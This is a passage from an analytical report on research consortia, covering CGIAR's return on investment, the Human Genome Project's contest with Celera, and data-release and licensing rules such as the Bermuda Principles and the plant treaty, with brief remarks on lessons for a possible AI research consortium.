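The 25 per cent figure assumes that half the gains had causes other than public research, such as more fertiliser, and that CGIAR and the national systems deserve equal credit for the rest. Economists often split the credit equally because they lack better information. One study of wheat used better information, the varieties' pedigrees, and gave CIMMYT 49 per cent. But developing countries' national systems spent about 43 times as much as CGIAR over the period, and Alston and colleagues call it "adventurous" to give CGIAR half of all the gains.

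Evenson and Gollin's simulation supports a similar figure. If half or slightly more of the Green Revolution would have happened without the centres, they account for 40 to 50 per cent of the gains from breeding. Half of the total benefits came from research, so CGIAR's share of the total is 20 to 25 per cent, which gives a ratio of about 6 to 7.5. The agreement is encouraging, but it relies on a guess about what national programmes would have done on their own.

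When both partners are necessary, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. If a Mexican cross is useless in India until an Indian breeder adapts it, the whole gain would be lost if either partner were missing, so each could claim all of it. A donor would learn more by asking what another dollar for the centres would achieve. It may achieve very little in a country whose research stations have lost their staff, whatever the ratio was in the past.

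### Whether evaluators chose the successes

Economists tend to study projects already known to have succeeded. Only 22 per cent of the estimates that Alston and colleagues converted covered a whole programme or institution, and 188 of the final 203 were about crops. Five were about managing natural resources, and their median was 2.9. CGIAR has moved money away from breeding, so the old average may be too high for its current work.

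The calculation with nine studies was partly a reply to this objection. It compares CGIAR's full costs, including failed projects and head offices, with the benefits of only nine successes. The ratio of benefits to costs is still 7.5 when CGIAR gets a quarter of the credit. However, one study of rice in South and South-East Asia accounts for about two-thirds of the benefits. Without it, the ratio falls to about 2.5, which is still a good return but far less impressive.

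Some of the original studies probably also overstate the benefits. Of three careful studies that Alston and colleagues examined, two assumed that research brings benefits quickly and ignored the knowledge farmers gained from other countries' research. The third allowed for longer delays and for knowledge from abroad, and found an average return of only 4 to 1 on public farm research in 71 countries. Alston and colleagues suspect that published ratios tend to be too high but cannot tell by how much.

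The people who produce this evidence also know one another well. Gollin sat on CGIAR's impact assessment panel while writing early drafts of the 2021 paper, and Gollin and Fuglie served on the review team for Alston and colleagues' report. Alston and colleagues still criticised Gollin's work, and the figures may well be sound. An AI consortium could avoid some of this doubt by deciding at the start which projects outsiders would evaluate, before anyone knew which had succeeded.

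### Environmental damage and unequal gains

Critics of the Green Revolution blame it for heavier use of fertiliser and irrigation water and for the loss of traditional varieties. Evenson and Gollin reply that higher yields also spared land. In their simulation without the new varieties, food prices rose and farmers in both rich and poor countries ploughed up more land. Gollin and colleagues' statistical results are consistent with this. Mantell (2003), reporting for the news site SciDev.Net, quotes Evenson and Gollin as also arguing that it is unclear how developing countries could have fed their growing populations with less damage. The land-sparing argument is strong on forests but weaker on water, because sparing forest in one place does not reduce river pollution elsewhere. Ratios based on yields and prices leave out both the pollution and the spared forest.

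Another objection is that the gains were unequal. In *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*, a 2003 summary of their study in *Science*, Evenson and Gollin note that farmers gained only where their costs fell by more than prices did. Suppose wheat sells for $200 a tonne and costs $150 to grow. A new variety cuts the cost to $110, and the bigger harvests push the price down to $170. A farmer who adopts the variety now earns $60 a tonne instead of $50, while one who cannot still pays $150 and earns only $20. Buyers save $30 a tonne. In *New report*, a summary of the *World Development* study, CGIAR also accepts that farmers who did not adopt the new technologies may have lost income.

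The IAASTD *Global Report*, an international assessment of agricultural science, cites estimates that modern farm science had not reached about a third of humanity. It also records that yields in sub-Saharan Africa rose by only 11 per cent while farmers there used 88 per cent more land.

Evenson and Gollin think it unreasonable to blame plant breeders for failing to improve the distribution of income. That is fair, but governments funded CGIAR largely to help poor people, so it matters who gained. Many poor people benefited because they spend much of their income on food, and food became cheaper. But Evenson and Gollin acknowledge that the long wait for suitable varieties was costly to African farmers who grew maize to sell, because better seed was lowering costs and prices elsewhere.

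## The contest between the public genome project and Celera

The Human Genome Project had to race a company to the same result, which CGIAR's centres rarely did because private firms bred few of the crops they worked on. In May 1998, the newly founded Celera announced that it would sequence the whole human genome within three years. The public project was then nearly eight years old and had sequenced about 4 per cent of human DNA.

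### The public project before 1998

The project began at the US Department of Energy, whose laboratories had studied radiation damage to genes since the 1940s and were used to running large projects. Most biologists were not used to such projects, and many opposed the idea. According to *Notes from a Revolution*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore estimated that the work would take 100 years, and others expected it to reduce funding for ordinary research grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) also hesitated, but endorsed the project in 1987 after a senator introduced a bill to put the energy department in charge. Congress gave both agencies start-up money for 1988.

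The project's $3 billion covered only the American part. The NIH paid about two-thirds of it and the energy department one-third, according to Lambright's *Managing “Big Science”* (2002). The Wellcome Trust and other governments added several hundred million dollars.

The NIH led the project but had little power over it. It could refuse a university its next grant, but it had no authority over the energy department's laboratories or the Wellcome Trust's Sanger Centre in England. By 1998 the project had 16 major centres. Lambright thinks they held together because of the NIH's informal leadership and the Bermuda Principles' rule that every centre must put its data in a public database within a day.

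Most of the early work went into mapping the chromosomes, improving the technology and sequencing simpler organisms. Francis Collins, who took over as director in 1993, soon worried that the project would miss its 2005 deadline. Robert Waterston of Washington University in St. Louis and John Sulston of the Sanger Centre urged Collins to start sequencing at full scale, even if the result was 99.9 per cent accurate rather than 99.99. Collins paid for pilot projects instead. *The Bermuda Triangle* explains that these were supposed to sequence about 3 per cent of the genome before more laboratories joined.

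By May 1998 the project had spent about $1 billion and sequenced 4 per cent of the genome. Waiting to sequence the rest made some sense because the cost was falling. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Private Sector and HGP* puts the cost of sequencing one letter of DNA at about $10 when the project began and 10 to 20 cents by 2001. Three billion letters would have cost $30 billion at the starting price, ten times the project's whole budget, but $300 million to $600 million at the later one.

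### Two ways to put a genome together

Sequencing machines of the time could read only about 550 letters of DNA at a stretch, far short of a whole chromosome. In a method called shotgun sequencing, scientists broke many copies of the DNA into random fragments, read those, and used a computer to join the reads whose ends matched. This works well for bacteria. Human DNA is harder because it contains many nearly identical stretches, so two reads can match even though they come from different chromosomes.

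To deal with repeats, the public project's scientists cut the genome into overlapping fragments of about 170,000 letters, grew copies of each in bacteria, and worked out where on the chromosomes each one belonged. They then used the shotgun method on one fragment at a time and joined the results. Any mistake the computer made was confined to a fragment whose location they already knew.

Celera skipped the map, broke up the whole genome at once and used a computer to assemble about 27 million reads. It handled the repeats by reading both ends of fragments whose approximate lengths it knew (2,000, 10,000 or 50,000 letters). If one end lies just before a repeat and the other just after it, the program can put the two neighbouring pieces in the right order and about the right distance apart, even if the sequence between them is unknown.

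Craig Venter, who became Celera's president, had already shown that the whole-genome method worked on a small scale. In 1995, after the NIH turned down a funding request, Venter's institute published the first complete genome of a free-living organism, a bacterium with 1.8 million letters of DNA. James Weber, a geneticist from Wisconsin, recommended the method for human DNA at the 1996 Bermuda meeting, but most other scientists there dismissed it. Three leaders of the public centres, Waterston, Lander and Sulston, later explained why in *On the sequencing of the human genome*. Mapping was only a small part of the total cost, so skipping it would save little, and they feared that turning the result into a finished sequence would then cost much more.

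### How much of the genome a given coverage misses

Coverage is the number of times that the reads would cover the genome if someone laid them end to end. With N reads of L letters each and a genome of G letters, coverage is c = NL/G. A random read has a chance of L/G of including any particular letter, so the chance that all N reads miss it is:

(1 − L/G)<sup>N</sup> ≈ e<sup>−c</sup>

This is also the share of the genome that nobody has read. The table applies the formula to a genome of 2.9 billion letters. The coverage figures for Celera's final data and for the public data it added come from its own paper, *The sequence of the human genome* (2001).

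| Data | Coverage (c) | Share missed | Letters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celera's reads in January 2000 | 1.75 | 17% | 504 million |
| Celera's reads in its 2001 paper | 5.11 | 0.6% | 17.5 million |
| Celera's reads plus the public data it used | 8.0 | 0.03% | 1 million |
| Celera's original plan | 10 | 0.005% | 130,000 |

The third row understates how much of the genome the combined data would miss. The formula assumes that reads fall at random over the whole genome, but the public data covered some regions thoroughly and others not at all. If the public data contained 90 per cent of the genome, Celera's reads would miss about 0.6 per cent of the other 10 per cent, so the combined data would lack 0.06 per cent of the genome, or nearly 2 million letters. That is still about nine-tenths less than Celera's reads alone would miss.

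A sequencing project also has to work out where each read belongs in the genome. At 5.11-fold coverage, 27 million random reads should leave roughly 165,000 gaps (N times e<sup>−c</sup>), and the pieces between them have to be put in order. Repeats make the ordering harder. When Celera later assembled the genome mainly from its own reads, the result contained 92.7 per cent of the nearly finished public sequence, although the formula implies that Celera had read more than 99 per cent of it. The two sides argued mostly about this ordering step.

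### Celera's plan and the public response

Perkin-Elmer funded Celera, and its subsidiary Applied Biosystems had just developed a much faster sequencing machine. Celera was to get 300 of these machines, worth $300,000 each, and said it could sequence the genome for $300 million in all. It planned to sell access to a database of the genome and of the differences between people's DNA, and to patent a limited number of genes. It also promised to publish its raw data every three months. When members of the public project objected that they published theirs every day, Venter replied that a company did not have to release anything, according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

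Perkin-Elmer was likely to profit whatever the outcome. The group would own the only complete human sequence if Celera won, and the public centres would have to buy its machines to keep up. Perkin-Elmer's chief executive, Tony White, later said that the announcement had "set off an arms race" and that the company was in the arms business. The machine-making subsidiary reported sales of more than $1 billion in the year after Celera's launch.

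The public side first feared that Congress would decide the project was no longer needed. Within days the Wellcome Trust, which did not depend on Congress, doubled its support for the Sanger Centre to $330 million, by Lambright's account, and the centre took on a third of the genome. Sulston's memoir, *The Common Thread* (2002), gives $180 million as the Trust's grant for human sequencing up to the end of 2001, so the larger figure probably includes other work. The Trust also said it would lead the public effort if the NIH pulled out; with a single funder, the project might well have ended at that point.

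Collins then changed the goal. In September 1998 the NIH's advisers approved a "rough draft" of 90 per cent of the genome by the end of 2001, with the finished sequence to follow. In February 1999 the largest centres met in Houston and brought the draft forward to spring 2000. Waterston doubted that this was feasible and did not want to abandon the existing approach, which had already finished about 15 per cent of the sequence and could finish about half by the end of 2000. Sulston supported the draft, partly because publishing the sequence quickly would prevent anyone from patenting it.

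Collins also concentrated the money. In March 1999 the NIH gave $81.6 million for ten months to three centres: $34.9 million to the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, $33.3 million to Washington University and $13.4 million to Baylor College of Medicine in Houston. The energy department's laboratories received another $40 million. Together with the Sanger Centre, these laboratories and the three centres became known as the G5 and did about 85 per cent of the sequencing. Their directors reported their output to one another by telephone every Friday. Technicians on shifts took over much of the work from doctoral students, and Waterston's laboratory ran 19 hours a day.

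Partners outside the G5 learned of the new timetable when it was announced. André Rosenthal, who led the German effort, had risked his career to persuade the German government to accept free release of data, and told *Science* that the announcement made Germany seem unnecessary. At a meeting in May 1999, the German, French and Japanese groups won recognition of their claims to parts of certain chromosomes, but only for as long as they kept up. The push for speed made the consortium less international, and the countries that lost the most had followed its rules.

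The American partners nearly split too. In 1999 the energy department, which was responsible for three chromosomes, considered letting Celera help with them. The NIH objected, the British government raised the matter with the US government, and the department dropped the idea.

### The failed talks and the arranged tie

Collaboration between the public project and Celera was plausible because Celera had sequenced the fruit fly with a publicly funded team led by Gerald Rubin at Berkeley. The fly data went into the public databases without restrictions. Eric Lander, who directed the Whitehead Institute, hoped for a similar deal on the human genome and drafted a statement of principles.

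The two sides met in late December 1999. Celera wanted to stop other companies from using the combined data commercially for three to five years, while Collins would accept a year at most. By Sulston's account, Celera also wanted to control the joint database and asked the public project to stop producing and releasing its own data once there was enough for a complete draft. Sulston was not neutral and did not attend the meeting, but Lambright's account of the commercial terms is similar. Celera had a reason for its demands, since any competitor could otherwise copy the joint database and sell it.

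In February 2000 Collins and three colleagues sent Celera a letter with a one-week deadline. The Wellcome Trust leaked it a day early, just after Celera had raised almost $1 billion by selling shares. The public side had expected the letter to expose Celera, but the leak made the public scientists look underhand, and Collins could not control the Trust, his partner in the project. About a week later Bill Clinton and Tony Blair called for raw genome data to be free to all researchers, and biotechnology shares fell sharply.

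Clinton told the White House science adviser to "make these guys work together". Ari Patrinos of the energy department invited Collins and Venter home for beer and pizza, and after several such evenings they agreed to announce their drafts together on 26 June 2000, a day when Clinton and Blair were both free. According to *Life Will Never Be the Same* (Strivens, 2000), the public centres had reported at a conference in May that 85 per cent of the genome was in draft. Sulston doubts that they had reached 90 per cent by the announcement, and writes, "Yes, we were just a bunch of phonies!" A plan to publish together broke down that December, and in February 2001 the public project's paper appeared in *Nature* and Celera's in *Science*.

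### How far Celera relied on the public data

Celera's paper described two ways of assembling the genome, and both combined the company's own reads with public data. In March 2002, Waterston and colleagues argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the paper therefore provided neither a test of the whole-genome method nor an independent sequence.

Waterston and colleagues objected mainly to how Celera had combined the public data with its own. Celera cut the public sequences into 550-letter segments, each overlapping the next by half, and fed these to its program along with its own reads. It did this to break up mistakes in the public data. But segments spaced so evenly leave no gaps and are easy to rejoin, so Waterston and colleagues thought the program had largely rebuilt what the public project had already assembled. They added that Celera had used public maps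 to place its pieces on the chromosomes. For its second assembly, which it used for all its biological findings, Celera also sorted the reads by the public project's mapped fragments.

Two weeks later, Celera's scientists Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*. They pointed out that they had started from 677,708 separate pieces of public sequence, most of them short and in no known order, rather than from the public project's assembled genome. They argued that Celera's own paired reads had put the pieces in order over long distances. Half of Celera's sequence lay in ordered stretches of more than 3.56 million letters, compared with 0.27 million for the public draft. They counted one ordering mistake every 70,000 letters in the public draft.

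Each side ran simulations with chromosome 22, which the public project had already finished. Half of the sequence lay in unbroken pieces at least as long as the length in the table's last column.

| Simulation by | Data given to the program | Length in letters |
|---|---|---|
| Waterston and colleagues | Chromosome 22, random reads, 2-fold | About 2,000 |
| Waterston and colleagues | Chromosome 22, random reads, 5-fold | 11,000 |
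| Waterston and colleagues | Chromosome 22, evenly spaced segments, 2-fold | 421,000 |
| Myers and colleagues | The same kind of segments, exact matches only | 2,488,500 |
| Myers and colleagues | The same, allowing for errors in the data | 256,000 |
| Myers and colleagues | The same, mixed with the rest of the public data | 20,400 |
| Myers and colleagues | All the public data | 6,800 |

Both sets of results are believable. Evenly spaced segments preserve an assembly if the original sequence was finished, but only about a fifth of the public data was. Three-quarters was still a rough draft in short pieces, with little order to preserve. Waterston and colleagues therefore probably exaggerated how much of the long-range order came from the public project. They were right on the narrower point, though. Myers and colleagues conceded that neither assembly was a completely "pure" use of the whole-genome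 method, and their reply did not dispute that Celera had needed public maps to place its pieces.

Better evidence came in 2004, when Istrail, Sutton and colleagues described a later assembly in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*. Celera had made it in December 2001 from its own reads and 104,000 pairs of public reads from the ends of large fragments. The order and direction of its pieces agreed with the nearly finished public sequence for 97 per cent of the DNA, and it filled some gaps in that sequence. Holding (2004) reported for *The Scientist* that Venter hoped this would end "all this whining" about the public data.

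Celera's new assembly showed that its method could work on human DNA, which many on the public side had doubted in 1996. But Celera's programmers had improved the software since February 2001, so the result did not show that the company could have published an equally good genome alone at that time. The public method still did better on long, nearly identical repeats, which accounted for about half of what the new assembly failed to span.

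### Whether competition helped

Most outside accounts credit the rivalry with speeding up the public project. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the project probably would not have finished so early without Celera. Lambright calls competition critical to the project's success but says it could also have ruined it. The project finished in 2003, two years ahead of schedule, which is consistent with these accounts.

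Some of that gain would have come without Celera. Waterston and Sulston had proposed faster and rougher sequencing years before the company existed, and Collins was discussing tighter coordination with the main centres in December 1997. The new machines, which Applied Biosystems had developed partly because public centres wanted them, would have been on sale anyway. Celera probably made the public project more willing to pay for hundreds of machines at once and to offend the smaller centres. It is hard to say how many years this saved, because nobody knows whether the project would have met its 2005 deadline without the competition.

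Critics of the contest argued that it harmed the quality of the results. Phil Green, a geneticist at the University of Washington, wrote that it had produced "widespread misinformation, exaggerated claims and a compromised product" (quoted in Weitzman 2002, *Quick to respond*). Maher's *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces* reports that Green also thought competition encourages shortcuts. George Church of Harvard compared the two drafts and disagreed. He found them surprisingly similar in quality and thought the rivalry had improved the public one, according to the Harvard Gazette's *In human genome race, competition spurred better science*.

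Green was right about the draft, which had gaps and pieces in the wrong order. But the public centres went on to finish the sequence, and by 2004 even Celera's former scientists were using it as the standard for judging their own. The race lowered the quality of the sequence biologists had in 2001 but, as far as the evidence shows, didn't affect the quality of the one they had in 2003. Collins also argued, reasonably, that a rough version of nearly the whole genome is more useful to someone hunting for a disease gene than a perfect version of half of it. The compromise did little harm because the centres still had money and a reason to finish after the announcement; a consortium whose funders had lost interest by then would have been left with the draft.

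Lambright reports that the public project and Celera spent about the same on their genome drafts from 1998 to 2001. Comparing the public project's $3 billion total with Celera's $300 million overstates Celera's efficiency, because the $3 billion covers more than a decade of work, including maps and tools that Celera used.

### Open data and a closed rival

In January 2000 Celera announced that it had sequenced 81 per cent of the genome and that, with the public data, it had 90 per cent. The public centres had about half the genome in draft, at much greater depth. Because Celera's reads covered a random 81 per cent, the public half could be expected to supply about half of the missing 19 per cent, or roughly 9 per cent of the genome. Many readers mistook that 9 per cent for the public project's whole contribution.

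Sulston complained that Celera would "hoover up" the public data and charge for the result. A simple calculation supports his complaint. If the public project has released a share p of the genome and Celera has separately read a share q, Celera can offer its customers p + q(1 − p), while everyone else has p. In January 2000 p was about 0.5 and q was 0.81, so Celera could offer about 90 per cent of the genome against the public's 50. The public project could never get ahead on this measure, because Celera could use everything it released. The free data also saved Celera money. The company had planned tenfold coverage but stopped at about fivefold, which Sulston believes was possible because it could build on the public data.

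But the same formula explains why Celera's position was weak. Celera could charge only for the difference, q(1 − p), which shrank as the public project progressed. The difference was about 40 percentage points when p was 0.5 and no more than 10 when p reached 0.9. At 0.99 it would be at most 1. Celera could still sell software, analysis and convenience, but customers could increasingly get the sequence itself for free.

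Some of those customers helped bring this about. Celera had planned to sell a catalogue of the single-letter differences between people's DNA. In April 1999, ten large drug companies contributed $3 million each and the Wellcome Trust added $14 million to build a free one, because it would have been wasteful for every company to make or buy its own. Firms that needed the data only as an input to their own work preferred sharing it with competitors to depending on one supplier.

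Celera's parent company decided to change Celera's direction, and Venter resigned in early 2002. By 2004 Celera's three assemblies of the human genome were in GenBank, the public database it had once hoped to outdo. Quest Diagnostics, a medical testing company, bought what remained of Celera in 2011.

The public project survived competition from Celera, which could use all its work, because the genome is finite. The public centres only had to keep sequencing until Celera had almost nothing left to add. A public laboratory that published its AI research would give companies the same advantage, but the companies would keep producing new models and methods, so the laboratory could not close the gap just by continuing its work.

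## Rules that keep shared results open

Publishing a result does not stop others from restricting its use. A company can patent a use of a published gene, or add its own data to a public database and charge for the combination, as Celera did. A consortium can put its results in the public domain early enough to leave little for anyone to patent, or share them only with people who agree by contract to keep them available to others. The genome laboratories relied mainly on early release, while CGIAR came to rely on contracts.

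### What the Bermuda Principles required

In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of human DNA. Until then, American agencies had given laboratories six months to release their data. John Sulston and Robert Waterston proposed daily release, and Sulston wrote the terms on a whiteboard.

According to the summary in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*, large publicly funded centres were to put all their human DNA sequences in the public domain. They were to release assembled stretches of more than 1,000 letters as soon as possible, which in some centres meant automatically every day. Finished sequences were to go to the public databases immediately. One aim was to prevent the large centres from gaining a privileged position in exploiting the data.

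Sulston and Waterston had already worked this way on the genome of a nematode worm. *The Bermuda Triangle* traces the daily rule to that project's practical needs. Daily release let outsiders spot mistakes early and made two laboratories less likely to sequence the same region. The rule was also meant to prevent patents. A patent office should grant a patent only for something new and not obvious, and a sequence already in a public database is hard to present as new. In 1991 the NIH had applied for patents on hundreds of gene fragments, most of unknown function. The patent office rejected the first applications in 1992, and the NIH gave up in 1994.

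Some leading scientists thought daily release was careless. Maynard Olson, a geneticist who boycotted the meeting, argued that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to check that its machines were working properly. Craig Venter and a colleague made a similar case in *Science*. Sulston replied that the daily data were only a preliminary version, which people could ignore if they preferred to wait. This was reasonable, provided that users could tell the preliminary data from the final version. In practice, daily release was often only a goal, and in 1997 some centres were still releasing data as rarely as once a quarter.

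### Grants, peer pressure and reluctant governments

The principles had no legal force. The scientists in Bermuda had voted as individuals, and few could commit a government. But the Wellcome Trust and the NIH together paid for 90 per cent of the project's human sequencing, and in 1996 both made rapid release a condition of their grants.

The NIH could not simply ban patents as well, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gives American universities and small businesses the first right to patent what they invent with public money. The NIH therefore told its grantees that raw sequence was unsuitable for patenting and that it would monitor their patent filings. It could have declared exceptional circumstances to get around the Act, but never did. The grantees seem to have complied anyway.

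The centres also policed one another. Each listed on a public index the regions it planned to sequence. From 1997, a centre could reserve only about three times as much DNA as it had released the year before, and for no more than a year, so one that withheld its data would soon lose its claims. Elbert Branscomb, who ran the energy department's sequencing institute, called the system "punishment by public humiliation".

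Other governments had rules that conflicted with daily release.

| Country | Obstacle | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Laboratories could keep data confidential for up to six months, after which a group of companies had three months' early access | By 1998 the research ministry had exempted the sequencing laboratories |
| Japan | Laboratories had up to three months to report finished sequence, and a government agency took about three more to check it | A new programme followed the principles from October 1998, under an unwritten agreement |
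| France | The research ministry wanted patents in return for its spending | The national sequencing centre released data from its own projects daily, without a formal policy |

These governments had a good reason to hesitate. An American inventor could publish a discovery and still apply for a patent within a year. Germany and many other countries had no such grace period, so a laboratory there that released a sequence overnight might lose the chance to patent a real invention based on it. The genome scientists' international organisation called for a grace period everywhere, but governments did not adopt one.

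The British and American funders prevailed mainly by threatening exclusion. In March 1997 Francis Collins of the NIH and Ari Patrinos of the energy department wrote to the German ministry that its programme would not count as part of the Human Genome Project if the restrictions continued. André Rosenthal, the leading German sequencer, threatened to turn down a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish immediately. The ministry gave in, and later said it could not trace any patents to the companies' early access. China joined in 1999 on condition that its funders accepted daily release.

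### The Clinton–Blair statement

In March 2000, Bill Clinton and Tony Blair publicly supported the rule. In the White House's *Joint Statement by President Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair* (2000), they called for free access to raw genome data and also wrote that patents and similar rights over "gene-based inventions" would be important for developing new medicines.

Investors seem to have overlooked the part about patents. BioCentury's *$10.4B knocked off genomics stocks* (2000) blamed the sell-off on mistaken reports, after a White House press briefing, that the patent office had decided nobody could patent genes. The Nasdaq biotechnology index fell more than 12 per cent that day. CNNfn's *Biotech takes a beating* (2000) reported that Celera's shares fell 25 per cent, while Lewis's *Clinton, Blair Stoke Debate on Gene Data* reported a fall of 19 per cent. On 5 April Clinton said that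 companies should be able to patent discoveries with specific commercial uses, and Celera's shares rose 56 per cent, according to BioCentury's *Clinton* (2000).

The statement changed no law and, as Seachrist pointed out in BioWorld, repeated a well-known goal. Investors missed an important distinction. People at Bermuda objected to patents on sequences whose function nobody knew, but few opposed all gene patents. Bruce Alberts and Aaron Klug, the presidents of the American and British national academies of science, explained the objection in *Nature* that month. Someone who patents a sequence without understanding it also lays claim to whatever other scientists later discover about it.

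### Why drug companies paid for open data

Some drug companies shared this objection for commercial reasons. In the early 1990s, Human Genome Sciences and Incyte were collecting gene fragments and applying for patents on them. Human Genome Sciences had also given the large drug company SmithKline Beecham exclusive rights to some uses of its fragments. A competitor such as Merck might have needed permission from several patent holders to study a disease involving many genes.

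In 1994 Merck announced it would pay Waterston's laboratory to sequence gene fragments and put them in GenBank, the American public database, within 48 hours. Merck received no special access to the data. By August 1995 the Merck Gene Index had released about 163,000 sequences. Merck earned its money from drugs, so it could give the sequences away, and publishing them made them harder for competitors to patent.

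When one company published data, secrecy also became less useful to others. Venter's non-profit institute supplied data to Human Genome Sciences, which wanted to keep them private for at least a year. Venter argued that withholding them had little point because Merck had already published similar sequences.

The SNP Consortium, a group of drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, extended this approach to a whole industry. It paid for a free alternative to the catalogue of DNA differences that Celera planned to sell. Like Merck, its members needed the data for their own work. Companies have much less reason to pay for the release of a product they sell.

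### Celera's terms of access

Celera protected its sequence mainly by contract. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, counted 1,682 genes, about 6 per cent of those then known, available only from Celera for some time between 2001 and 2003. Anyone could look at them on the company's website or on a free disc, but companies had to pay substantial fees and negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery, although everyone knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003.

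Academic scientists could use Celera's genome data for free, within limits. When *Science* agreed to publish Celera's paper, Smaglik (2000) reported that publicly funded researchers could download up to a million letters without signing an agreement. Company scientists had to promise not to commercialise their results or pass on the data. Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data* gives the academic limit as a million letters a week. At that rate, downloading the whole genome would have taken more than 55 years.

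Celera's business depended on barring customers from passing on its data, because a single customer could otherwise have put all of it in GenBank. A Celera representative told *Nature* that the company had offered to deposit the data there itself if users agreed not to compete with it. According to the representative, the public side replied that its international agreements did not allow such conditions.

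With the public sequence finished, Celera ended its subscription service in 2005 and released its human, mouse and rat data (Garrett, 2005, *More on Celera's release of genomics*). Its patents were never as extensive as its critics had feared. Venter received only 15 DNA patents from human sequencing, most of them for work done before Celera existed.

### Crop seeds held in trust

At first, CGIAR had little need for rules like these. Its centres gave away new varieties through national research systems, and international law had long treated seeds as the common heritage of humankind. Jefferson writes in *When Public Goods Go Private* that the centres considered private ownership of their research contrary to their mission. A few early exceptions came from IRRI, the rice institute, which had patented a reaper, a seed planter and insecticides made from rice plants.

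Free exchange became harder to defend in the 1980s, as companies and universities gained stronger rights over plants and genes. A country could give a traditional variety to a gene bank and later find that a foreign company had patented something bred from it. The Convention on Biological Diversity, which took effect in December 1993, recognised each state's sovereign rights over its genetic resources. But it did not settle who controlled the seeds CGIAR had already collected worldwide.

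In October 1994 twelve centres signed agreements with the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a United Nations agency, to hold their listed seed collections in trust for the international community. They promised not to claim ownership of the seeds or seek intellectual property rights over them, and to ask the same of anyone who received a sample.

Governments then negotiated broader rules in the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, adopted in 2001 and in force since 2004. The treaty created a common pool of 64 crops and groups of forage plants. The pool includes wheat, rice and maize but not soybeans. CGIAR's centres placed their collections under the treaty in 2006.

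Anyone who takes a sample from the pool accepts a standard material transfer agreement. Because the terms are the same for everyone, a breeder who needs samples from 30 countries does not have to negotiate 30 contracts. The recipient may use the seed for research, breeding and training, but may not claim rights that restrict access to it "in the form received". Anyone who passes the sample on must use the same agreement.

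Under the treaty, the recipient may sell a new variety bred from the sample. If other breeders are free to use that variety in their own crosses, payment is voluntary. If the recipient prevents this, for example with a patent, the standard charge is 0.77 per cent of sales (1.1 per cent after a 30 per cent deduction). On sales of $10 million, the recipient would pay $77,000 into an international fund that supports crop diversity, mainly in developing countries.

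### Why CGIAR came to hold intellectual property

The trust agreements covered the gene banks but did not settle what the centres should do with their own inventions. In 1992 CGIAR's leaders discussed two reasons to patent some of them. If a centre did not patent an invention, somebody else might, and then keep it from developing countries. A centre with patents would also have something to trade when it needed a company's technology. The leaders ruled out patenting simply to make money.

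CGIAR's guiding principles of 1996 kept publication as the norm and allowed intellectual property protection where it would help transfer technology or safeguard developing countries' interests. A panel that reviewed the subject in 1998 disagreed sharply, and Jefferson divides its members into three camps. "Maximalists" thought that biotechnology would feed the world only with strong patents and close ties to companies. "Rejectionists" wanted CGIAR to campaign against patents on living things and concentrate on work that companies neglected. The "adaptationists", whose view prevailed, accepted patents as unavoidable but wanted to use them sparingly because they were expensive to obtain and defend.

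CGIAR's 2012 policy also permits "limited exclusivity". A centre may give a partner the sole right to commercialise a variety or another invention if this is necessary to improve it or get it to more of the people it is meant for. The exclusive right must be as narrow as possible in duration, territory or field of use. Public bodies must still be able to use the invention for non-commercial research, and it must remain available in a food emergency.

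Patents have remained rare under this policy. From 2012 to 2021 the centres made 52 patent filings and seven applications for plant variety protection, a separate right for breeders. IRRI made 38 of the 59. There were fewer inventions than filings, because one invention accounted for nine filings in different countries and at different stages. By 2022 patent offices had granted only three of the patents. The centres earned little from them, and Jefferson finds that the possibility of obtaining patents did not substantially change what they studied.

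Exclusive contracts have become far more common. The centres signed 302 between 2012 and 2021, 273 of them in the last five years. Most were between CIMMYT and seed companies. One plausible argument for exclusivity is that a company may not pay to multiply and advertise a new maize hybrid if its competitors can sell the same one. But exclusivity also lets the company charge more. To learn whether these contracts got good seed to more farmers, CGIAR would need to compare exclusive varieties with similar ones that any company could sell.

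Jefferson considers the 2012 policy a fair compromise for centres that do very different work. But it leaves a lot to each centre's judgement, since the centre that wants a commercial partner also decides whether exclusivity is necessary.

### Public domain or binding licence

The public domain is simple because nobody has to sign anything and any database can copy the data. But publishing data prevents patents only on what is already published or obvious from it. Somebody who discovers what a published gene does may still patent a test or drug based on that discovery. The Human Genome Project's own laboratories obtained many patents on genetic material, and the project led to many more elsewhere. This was partly intentional, because the participants wanted companies to develop medicines. Companies such as Celera can also use public-domain data without having to share what they add.

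A licence can require users to share. In March 2000 *Nature* reported that the public genome project was studying a "click-wrap" contract, which users accept with a mouse click, to make everyone, including Celera, keep the data open. The project stayed with unconditional release, but some of its funders tried such a contract on its successor, the International HapMap Project. That $130 million project began in 2002 to map common patterns of variation in human DNA.

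HapMap's organisers worried that companies would combine the project's data with their own, patent the result and shut other researchers out. Users therefore had to promise not to prevent others from using the data on individual DNA samples, and to share these data only with people who had made the same promise. Most researchers could work under these terms, but the terms also kept the data out of other public databases, where scientists normally looked. Those databases could not include the data because their users had not made the promise, as NHGRI's *International HapMap Consortium Widens Data Access* (2004) explains.

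The consortium dropped the licence in December 2004. By then, it and a private company had published so much data that the consortium considered the patterns obvious and therefore impossible to patent. If the licence was useful at all, it was as temporary protection until there was enough public data to prevent such patents.

A licence also binds only the people who accept it, and someone has to notice when they break it. Strict terms may also deter companies. *NIH Data and Resource Sharing, Data Release and Intellectual Property Policies* warns that limits on later patents could discourage companies from developing medical products.

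The plant treaty also has weaknesses. A company may argue that a gene isolated from a seed is no longer in the form received. It can also breed from older samples obtained without the agreement. Increasingly, it may not need the seed, because it can read a plant's DNA sequence in a public database without signing anything. The agreement depends on controlling the physical sample, so free sequence data can undermine it.

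### What the rules needed to work

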